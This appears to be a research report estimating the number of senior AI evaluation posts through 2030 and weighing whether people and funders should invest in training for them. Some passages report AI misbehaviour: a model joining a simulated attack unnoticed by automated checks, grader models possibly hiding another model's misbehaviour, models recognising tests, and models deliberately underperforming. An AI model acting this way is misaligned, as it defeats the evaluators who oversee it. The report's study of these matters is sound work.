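METR's growth is a poor guide to the whole market. Its technical team has grown by about 40% a year, a rate that would turn 127 senior posts across the market into almost 490 by the end of 2030. But METR started very small and had an exceptional year of fundraising, while the UK institute's core budget is flat and the EU safety unit hardly grew over the summer. Overall growth at the AI companies is also a poor guide, because their hiring has shifted toward sales. Epoch AI found that sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

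The projections below therefore add or subtract posts for each group separately.

| Employer group | Late 2026 | Current funding continues | Audit laws and embedding spread | Money and support recede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National institutes | 32 | 44 | 71 | 25 |
| EU AI Office | 7 | 10 | 13 | 6 |
| Independent evaluators | 53 | 74 | 94 | 34 |
| AI companies | 38 | 54 | 64 | 30 |
| Overlap (assumed) | −3 | −4 | −6 | −2 |
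| **Senior posts at the end of 2030** | **127** | **178** | **236** | **93** |
| Average change a year | | +9% | +17% | −7% |

**If current funding continues**, employers fill the 17 budgeted posts and the EU gets its three. The evaluators other than METR and the AI companies each keep adding four posts a year. This case assumes that donors renew their commitments to METR, which would last only until about mid-2029 at its present rate of spending.

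**If audit laws and embedding spread**, the largest addition would come from a public budget rather than from the audits. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ten times its current budget. If 60% of that went on staff, the center could employ 240 people, with about 30 in senior evaluation posts, where it now has three. Those 27 extra posts are the least certain part of this case, because Congress can authorise money without providing it.

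Standing teams of embedded evaluators at four more developers would add ten senior posts, and legally required audits and verification would add another ten. The size of these teams seems about right for what advocates want. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuously assessing how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. Two people for each of these three areas would make a team of six, the same size as METR's team at Anthropic. The case also assumes two more senior people at each of the five AI companies to deal with the outsiders' findings, and an EU safety unit of 80.

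Some of these posts would still be empty in 2030. METR and the EU AI Office have both had the money to hire people but couldn't find them quickly.

**If funding and support shrink**, METR falls back to donations of $13.6m a year, which would pay for about 23 people, five of them senior evaluators. The other evaluation organisations lose a third of their senior posts. The UK institute doesn't replace everyone who leaves, some small institutes stop testing models themselves, and AI companies merge teams or release fewer models. These reductions are assumptions, but *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that evaluators' funding is concentrated among a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

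Several dated events will help to show which case is coming true:

| When | What to watch | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Whether the EU budget pays for the AI Office's contract posts | If it does not, the EU figure stays at about seven |
| From January 2027 | Whether the new Congress passes an audit law or gives the US center more money | Either would favour the expansion case, and the money would matter more |
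| 2028 | Illinois's first annual audits, and California's first recognised verification organisations | Expansion, if developers hire frontier evaluators for the work |
| 2029 | The deadline for AI auditors to register in California | A count of registered auditors, but not of senior evaluators |
| About mid-2029 | Whether donors renew METR's funding | If they do not, METR could lose half its senior posts |
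| March 2030 | The end of the UK institute's published allocations | A cut or an increase in the biggest public employer |

The state laws already passed will create few senior posts. Besides the laws in California and Illinois, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) list two smaller measures in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Connecticut may select up to five verification organisations for a pilot, and Virginia has only authorised a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

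Kalkar and colleagues want verification to cover ordinary businesses that use AI, such as an employer that screens job applicants with it. If legislators agreed, the number of AI auditors could grow greatly without adding any jobs in frontier evaluation.

Politics in late 2026 favours growth in evaluation jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that the main fundraising group opposed to AI regulation had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while groups that favour safety rules had become a major source of campaign money. House Democrats no longer have the approaching midterms as a reason to avoid giving Republicans a legislative win. But the White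 House still prefers voluntary commitments, and public support for safety standards doesn't by itself fund jobs.

Reasonable odds are 50% for continued funding, 30% for expansion and 20% for contraction, which gives an average of about 180 senior posts at the end of 2030. Because today's total is also uncertain, the 2030 number could range from about 55, if there are 75 posts now and contraction follows, to about 390, if there are 210 now and expansion follows.

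### What happens when AI does the evaluating

These projections assume that an evaluation will need as much human work in 2030 as it does now, which is unlikely. Teams spend most of their hours writing tasks, running tests, grading answers and reading model transcripts, and AI can already do part of each. Choosing which threats to test for and signing off on the conclusion take fewer hours and are done mainly by senior people.

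Running experiments is the easiest of these activities to hand over. In a July 2026 study, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. According to the newsletter MINT Research, the agents did all the engineering without human help. Nine of the eleven co-authors who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this never happened.

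The research itself was poor. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave the agents' versions 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what would be good enough to publish, failed to abandon bad approaches, and responded unimaginatively when they found flaws in the research design. Senior evaluators need these kinds of judgment. But the study consisted of five runs on two papers, and developers have released stronger models since, so it is a poor basis for predicting what AI will be unable to do in 2030.

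Grading is harder to automate than it looks. In March 2026 METR's *Notes* described a test of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code, all of which had passed the automatic tests. An evaluation that relied on the automatic score would therefore have overstated how useful the agents were. Someone has to notice a gap like this, decide how much it matters and design a better measure.

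The difficulty of writing tasks is partly a lack of materials, not just labour. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Twenty would cost $1m to $2m, as much as employing two to four METR staff for a year. One AI company suggested letting its model search the open internet for flaws instead. That would save money, but a senior person would have to decide whether the test had become more dangerous than the capability it measured.

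Transcript review is probably the task AI has changed most. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a person needed an hour for each transcript and ten seconds for each entry, reading everything would take more than 4,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. Without AI, the investigators would have read only a small sample, so the agents replaced few people.

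Automated review can miss the behaviour it is meant to find. Charnock and colleagues describe an Anthropic model, nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", that had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. When one AI system grades another, the grader might also help the other model hide its misbehaviour.

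In November 2026, METR published a good example of the extra judgment that automation can require. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. The agents saved the researchers a lot of work, but anyone relying on a reassuring result from an alignment test now has to consider whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

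Whether automation raises or lowers the demand for senior reviewers depends on two quantities, the number of results and the share that need a senior person's attention:

**senior review hours = results × share needing senior review × hours per review**

Suppose, hypothetically, that a team produces 100 results for each model and a senior evaluator spends four hours on each of 20 of them, or 80 hours in total. If AI increases the number of results to 1,000, the work rises to 200 hours if 5% need attention, but falls to 40 if only 1% do. Senior work therefore grows unless AI filters out enough routine results that the share needing attention falls by a larger factor than the number of results rises. Models that cheat and recognise tests make this filtering harder.

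More work leads to more posts only if someone pays for them, and longer tests use money that could pay salaries. A team that gets only a few days with a model may use automation to meet the deadline and leave the extra results unread.

AI could change the 2030 total substantially. The following estimates assume that senior evaluators now spend half their time designing tasks, supervising tests and reading transcripts, and the other half choosing threats, interpreting evidence and signing off conclusions. If AI halves the first kind of work and leaves the second unchanged, the 178 posts in the continued-funding case fall to about 134. If the second kind also grows by half, because there are more results to judge, the total stays at 178. If the second kind doubles instead, the total rises to about 222.

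Demand for senior people seems somewhat more likely to rise slightly than to fall through 2030. Brundage and colleagues expect AI auditing to rely heavily on automation because it must grow much faster than financial auditing did, but they still want professional judgment about the results. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that public institutes should recruit expert human evaluators and that current pay may undervalue them. These are recommendations, not measurements of demand.

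The field could also be much smaller. If AI became reliable at everything except choosing which threats to consider and signing off, an organisation might need only two senior people. Thirty such organisations would employ 60, fewer than in the contraction case. They would keep those people because a government or court needs a named person to hold responsible, and because a model should not approve its own release.

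Junior posts are more exposed to automation, since many evaluators start by running tests and checking transcripts. If employers automate this work without finding another way to train beginners, they will have fewer candidates for senior posts a few years later, even if the number of senior posts hardly changes.

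## Whether the number of posts justifies preparing for one

An estimated 39 senior evaluation posts open worldwide each year, and people who already do this work will take many of them. Most people who prepare for such a post will therefore never hold one. Preparing could still be a good decision if the post is valuable enough, or if the preparation leads to something else worth doing. The decision can be written as a formula:

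**expected value = chance of getting a post × years it lasts × value added over the next-best candidate + chance of missing it × value of the fallback − cost of preparation**

Each term is in points, where one point is a year's work by a typical senior evaluator. A point is worth roughly $450,000, the loaded annual cost assumed for each member of METR's staff. Staying in one's present job scores zero, so a positive total favours preparing.

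If a fifth of senior staff leave each year, the average post lasts five years. The value a new hire adds depends on who, if anyone, would otherwise have had the job. If the runner-up would have done 70% as well, the hire adds 0.3 points a year. If the post would have stayed empty, the hire adds a full point a year. The fallback is whatever the preparation leads to if the person doesn't get a post, again compared with their present job. The cost of preparing is mostly lost pay.

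### Openings and the runner-up

The chance of getting a post depends on how many open up while someone is looking and how many other suitable people want them, and hardly at all on the total number of posts. A field with 1,000 posts that 2% of people leave each year has 20 openings a year, about half as many as this field has with 127 posts. In May 2026, when the EU AI Office had about 140 staff, 80,000 Hours listed one open role there.

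If employers fill half of the 39 openings by promoting their own staff or hiring from each other, about 20 are left for newcomers. With 100 serious candidates, each has a 20% chance of getting one in a given year, and with 400 the chance is 5%. Nobody has counted the serious candidates, and the nearest guide is the competition for training places. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, for about 120 offers, but most of them were probably not aiming at senior evaluation posts.

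Strong competition for a job may not make the best candidate easy to replace. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated hiring rounds with different numbers of applicants. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied. It levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant was only a modest setback. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, the gap grew. A larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional, and this outweighed the larger number of good runners-up.

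A tiny market can therefore reward a few people very well, but only if ability varies that much. The article's author was unsure whether it does, and noted that the gap may be smaller in practice because employers misjudge applicants and people who would be bad at a job seldom apply for it. The last of ten people hired from one advertisement is also far more replaceable than the first. In the log-normal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the best two.

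Professional recruiters disagree about the size of the gap between the top candidate and the runner-up. In an online discussion, a recruiter with more than six years' experience at one charity guessed that the top candidate might have twice the impact, which would make the gap half of that candidate's output. A sceptic started from survey answers that put the gap at about a third of the job's value, but thought the figure should be considerably lower, especially for junior posts. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 points a year seem reasonable for a senior evaluator who beats another qualified applicant.

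A larger pool of applicants makes the person hired more valuable, but it also raises the standard for getting hired, so any particular applicant is unlikely to get the job. Someone one standard deviation above the average has about a one-in-five chance of being the best of ten applicants, and practically no chance of being the best of a hundred.

### Arguments for preparing

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast in May 2026 that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to seven and a half years. Todd gave this backlog as a reason to donate, but if Beth Barnes is right that METR lacks people more than money, it is a better reason to become someone METR would hire.

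This argument is weaker for beginners. MATS Research, the nonprofit that runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they mainly hired people who needed little supervision. Such a shortage improves an experienced specialist's prospects but may worsen a graduate's, because the people who would train the graduate are busy.

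Barnes believes METR can raise new money, but this mainly helps people who can apply soon. The current funding of METR and the UK institute will probably run out by spring 2030. Someone who starts six years of preparation now will be looking for a job in late 2032, and nobody has yet promised to pay for jobs at that date.

The posts can also influence important decisions. Barnes argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that companies should evaluate their best existing model before training a bigger one, to check how close it is to a dangerous threshold and whether the right safeguards will be ready in time. Once the new model exists, someone could steal it, employees will want to use it, and the company has already spent a great deal on it. Evaluators consulted before training may therefore prevent problems that they could only report if consulted just before release.

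Barnes described how evaluation ought to work and criticised the emphasis on tests before release. OpenAI's staged reviews and METR's standing team at Anthropic have since given evaluators a say earlier, but the companies still make the decisions. Barnes also warned that models may recognise tests and deliberately do badly on them. A post's influence therefore depends heavily on the quality of the tests, which favours adding a few very good people over many competent ones.

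Another argument for preparing is that the skills are useful in other jobs. In a 2026 online essay, a security specialist at a software company urged people with AI safety skills to look beyond frontier companies. He wants every organisation that uses AI in important ways to have someone responsible for the AI's safety, as banks do for their financial models and airlines do for flight safety. A model that is safe in the laboratory may do harm when a hospital uses it to decide which patients to treat first, and its developer may not know.

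The essay's author makes an exception for weapons that could cause mass casualties, because he accepts that nobody working at a later stage can replace what evaluations at AI companies do about these dangers. So his argument makes the fallback look better for people who miss a frontier evaluation post, without reducing the value of the post itself. The operator of an online job tracker similarly advises people not to search only for "AI safety" in job titles, because related work also appears under security, trust and safety, and compliance.

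Someone who prepares by learning to attack computer systems, design experiments and judge whether evidence supports a claim can use those skills in many other jobs. Knowing one evaluation suite in detail is less useful, since the suite may be obsolete within a year or two.

### Arguments against

Critics can point to the small number of openings and to the field's reliance on a few recurring funders, which *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* documented. Some training also depends on a few donors. MATS Research says it could not run upcoming programmes or keep essential staff without Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. If a major donor stopped funding the field, training places and jobs might disappear together, and people who had just finished training would be competing with newly redundant evaluators. A fallback job in banking or government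 would be much less exposed to this risk than one at another AI safety nonprofit.

The route to a senior post may also be long, and advice on timing differs because it concerns different jobs. Todd has a plan for moving into AI risk work within months. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect about a year of training and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. MATS Research's interviewees found even three-month research projects too short to tell who could work independently. Months may be enough to enter the field, and a year to become an engineer in it, but employers want to see a senior evaluator's judgment over a longer period.

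The interviewees also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years and to make good research judgment more valuable. They said senior engineers already get more out of AI tools because they notice badly designed code that juniors often accept. This was a summary of impressions, not a measurement. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in the previous (2024) edition had held up, the reply was that MATS Research had not expressly checked.

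Todd is more relaxed about automation. He points to American radiologists, who earn around $500,000 a year even though AI is good at reading images, because that task takes up only about a third of their time. His other example, bank tellers, is less comforting. Cash machines halved the number of staff each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open, so total teller employment rose for 20 years, then fell once people could bank on their phones. If evaluation follows the same course, demand for senior people would rise for a while before it dropped, and those who arrived early would benefit most.

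Finally, some jobs in the field may do harm, which would give them a negative value in the formula. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) advises people to choose both the role and the company carefully, and to be willing to leave if they conclude that the work is harmful. A candidate with a good fallback outside AI companies can more easily turn down or leave a harmful job.

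### Three people who might prepare

The table applies the formula to three people who each prepare full-time for a year and then apply for a year. Every input is an assumption, including the five-year length of each post and the division of the 20 or so openings for newcomers.

| | Experienced biosecurity or cybersecurity specialist | Machine-learning researcher | Policy graduate with no technical record |
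|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable openings ÷ serious candidates | 8 ÷ 40 | 9 ÷ 90 | 3 ÷ 150 |
| Chance of a senior post | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Value added per year in the post | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Value of the fallback | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cost of one year's preparation | 0.3 (about $135,000) | 0.5 (about $225,000) | 0.2 (about $90,000) |
| **Expected value** | **+0.34** | **+0.01** | **+0.02** |
| Expected value if the fallback is worth nothing | +0.10 | −0.35 | −0.18 |

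**The specialist** has a clear reason to prepare. The total is 0.20 × 5 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.34. This is the only case in which the chance of a post justifies preparing without counting the fallback. The total stays positive across the range of estimated openings, from +0.10 with 11 a year to +0.73 with 84. If the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the total rises to +0.94.

Someone who has spent ten years on dangerous pathogens or network attacks already knows the part of the job that takes longest to learn, and mostly needs to learn how models behave and how to test them. MATS opened a biosecurity track for autumn 2026, according to MATS Research's *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. A specialist who applies to one of its other tracks may be at a disadvantage. In the summer 2026 selection for the empirical track, MATS multiplied applicants' research-skills scores by 1.0 for directly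 relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Research skills made up half of the total score, so an applicant who scored 80 out of 100 on every part before this adjustment would end up with 80 if their experience was direct and 64 if it was distant.

**The machine-learning researcher** breaks even, mainly because a year without pay costs so much. But three months may be enough, and if the chances stayed the same, the total would rise to +0.39. A researcher could also keep their salary and build and publish an evaluation on evenings and weekends.

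Most of the benefit of preparing comes from the other jobs it can lead to, such as a less senior evaluation post or other safety research. MATS Research found that companies prefer their own engineers for putting safety measures into products, but will consider outsiders for research roles if they have particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models. At these odds, preparing is not worthwhile for a researcher who dislikes all the likely alternatives.

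**The policy graduate** also roughly breaks even, and almost all of the value again comes from the fallback. The chance of a senior post is only 2%, but it is above zero because some of these posts involve judging a company's written safety case rather than running models. Spending a year on that chance makes little sense when there is a more direct route to a policy job. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes finding a policy job three months after leaving a software job in 2023, though the writer had expected the move to take years. This is a single success, and the writer warns that it may not generalise.

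The graduate may even have an advantage in policy work. MATS Research's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates did not understand how governments make decisions, and said people learn this mainly by working in government. Three months of preparation for a policy job would cost about $22,500, a quarter of the assumed cost of a full year.

### If preparation takes six years

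Longer preparation should improve the chances of getting a senior post. Suppose that six years of preparation raise them to 25% for the specialist, 20% for the researcher and 10% for the graduate, who might use the time to earn a technical doctorate. Suppose also that AI will have changed the work beyond recognition eight years from now, so a post that starts after six years of preparation lasts only two.

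| | One year | Six years | Highest yearly cost at which six years break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | +0.34 | −1.4 | About $32,000 |
| Machine-learning researcher | +0.01 | −2.6 | About $33,000 |
| Policy graduate | +0.02 | −1.0 | About $17,000 |

The losses come mainly from giving up six years of pay for a one-in-four chance, not from automation. Even if the specialist's post lasted the full five years, the total would still be −1.1.

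The last column matters more for most people. Six years of paid work at a security company, a public-health agency or a regulator may cost almost nothing, since the person would have had to work somewhere anyway. A funded doctorate costs the difference between its stipend and a salary. A long route is therefore reasonable if each step would be worthwhile even without an evaluation post at the end, but not if that post is the only reward.

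Todd's advice on timing supports this. He describes three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to plan around the earliest. A senior official has influence now and would waste it by going back to study, whereas a new graduate has little to lose by building skills that become useful later. But the graduate shouldn't choose skills that are useful only in frontier evaluation, because the earliest scenario could make them useless before the graduate has finished learning them.

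Someone who starts with a year can also decide at the end of it whether to continue. MATS Research found that employers give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and less to interviews, credentials and even publications. So a paid trial, a short contract or a fellowship with a respected evaluator would be a good reason to continue. If a year of applications produces none of these, five more years of private study probably won't help much.

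### What training programmes publish about their alumni

Fellowships are the usual way to get that first collaboration, and several publish what happened to their fellows. The figures below come from MATS and from Talos Network, which trains people for European AI policy. Those for the American Horizon Fellowship come from Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

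| Programme | What fellows do | Published result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Ten to twelve weeks of research with a mentor | About 80% of alumni, out of 446 fellows over four years | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| Talos | Eight weeks of training, a week in Brussels and a placement of four to six months | 70% of alumni (58 of 83), 2022 to 2025 | A role contributing directly to advanced AI policy and safety |
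| Horizon | A full-time policy placement of one to two years | Over 90% of alumni | A full-time role in policy or government |

These results don't measure how many alumni hold senior evaluation posts. If 80% of 446 MATS fellows work in AI safety or security, that is about 357 people. This is nearly three times the estimated number of senior evaluators worldwide, so most of these fellows must have other jobs.

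The programmes also choose unusually capable people. Mason-Williams (2025), who was already working on a doctorate, recalls in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow* that Talos selected his cohort of 20 from thousands of applicants. Many people who pass such a selection would have found good jobs anyway. Comparing fellows with similar applicants who just missed a place would be a much better test of the programmes' effect, but none of the published figures does this. MATS has the data to do it because it ranks its applicants.

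A more detailed 2025 alumni survey by MATS has two problems. Its 123 respondents chose to take part, which probably favours those who were doing well. Its table also shows that 83% to 100% of each cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, but the summary below the table gives the share as "50–80%+". The survey is more useful on why alumni thought the programme had helped. They mentioned better skills 32 times, but a stronger CV, professional connections or a mentor's reference 75 times in total. A 2024 MATS alumni study also found graduates on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds more capable models, so a high placement rate doesn't guarantee that fellows do the work their funders had in mind.

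Some fellows move to another fellowship instead of a job. Christopher Clay reviewed more than 600 alumni profiles from nine late-stage programmes, including MATS and Talos, and found that over 10% had done another fellowship afterwards. He considered this inefficient. A second fellowship may make sense for someone changing direction, but a programme that counts it as a placement would overstate how many people employers had hired.

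### The funder's question

A foundation deciding whether to pay for training has different things to weigh from the person who wants to be trained. A 2% chance of a senior post is poor odds for one graduate, but a funder that supports 50 such graduates can expect one to become a senior evaluator, and many of the others will do useful work. But if a candidate narrowly beats an equally good rival, the candidate gains a career and the funder gains nothing, because the rival would have done the job just as well.

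The cost of each additional senior evaluator is:

**cost per additional evaluator = cost per trainee ÷ (share who become senior evaluators × share of those who would not have done so otherwise)**

MATS offers its autumn fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over ten weeks that comes to about $30,000 per fellow, before housing, meals, travel and staff. If we assume that 5% of fellows eventually become senior evaluators, and that half of those would not have done so without the programme, each additional evaluator costs at least $30,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $1.2m. That is about as much as METR would spend on one employee in two years and eight months. The price is reasonable if the person then works as an evaluator for five years, and training the other 95% of fellows also has some value.

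The same calculation is much less favourable to a second programme. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. If each takes 120 people, it will train 360 a year, and 5% of them is 18, almost as many as the estimated 20 senior openings for newcomers. Further fellows would mostly compete with the first 360 for the same posts, so a smaller share would add to the number of evaluators, and each additional evaluator would cost more.

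This limit applies only to senior frontier evaluation. A funder that also wants AI specialists in regulators, hospitals and banks has far more posts to fill. The essay on looking beyond frontier companies argues that what is scarce there is funded jobs, not capable people. If that is right, the funder should pay for salaries before more courses.

Within frontier evaluation, MATS Research's findings suggest spending on whatever saves senior people's time. Some of its interviewees wanted work trials of about four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates as longer fellowships do, though the research would be less finished. Others wanted longer assessments because they could not tell after three months who could work alone. A funder could give many people a short trial and a few of them a long placement. The interviewees also wanted mentors to assess every fellow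 in the same way, covering research judgment, speed, communication and independence. This would cost very little and give the next employer more information about each fellow.

Secondments suit experienced people better than courses do. If a funder pays a specialist's $135,000 salary for a year, the chance of a senior post is 20%, as in the worked case, and half of the successes are due to the funding, each additional evaluator costs $1.35m. That is close to the figure for a MATS fellowship, but the specialist could be doing senior work within a year or two, while a recent graduate may need several more. Horizon also runs a programme that offers mid-career professionals financial support for a transition of 3 to 12 months, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026).

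A secondee normally has a job to return to, which removes most of the risk of not getting an evaluation post. The home employer also gets back someone who understands frontier models, so the money isn't wasted if no post opens. But the funder needs to check what work the secondee will do. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Policy Fellowship for Alex Moltzau* describes an expert whom a Norwegian ministry seconded to the EU AI Office when it opened. He joined the compliance unit and leads its work on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. This experience is useful to a national government, but it would not train him to judge whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release.
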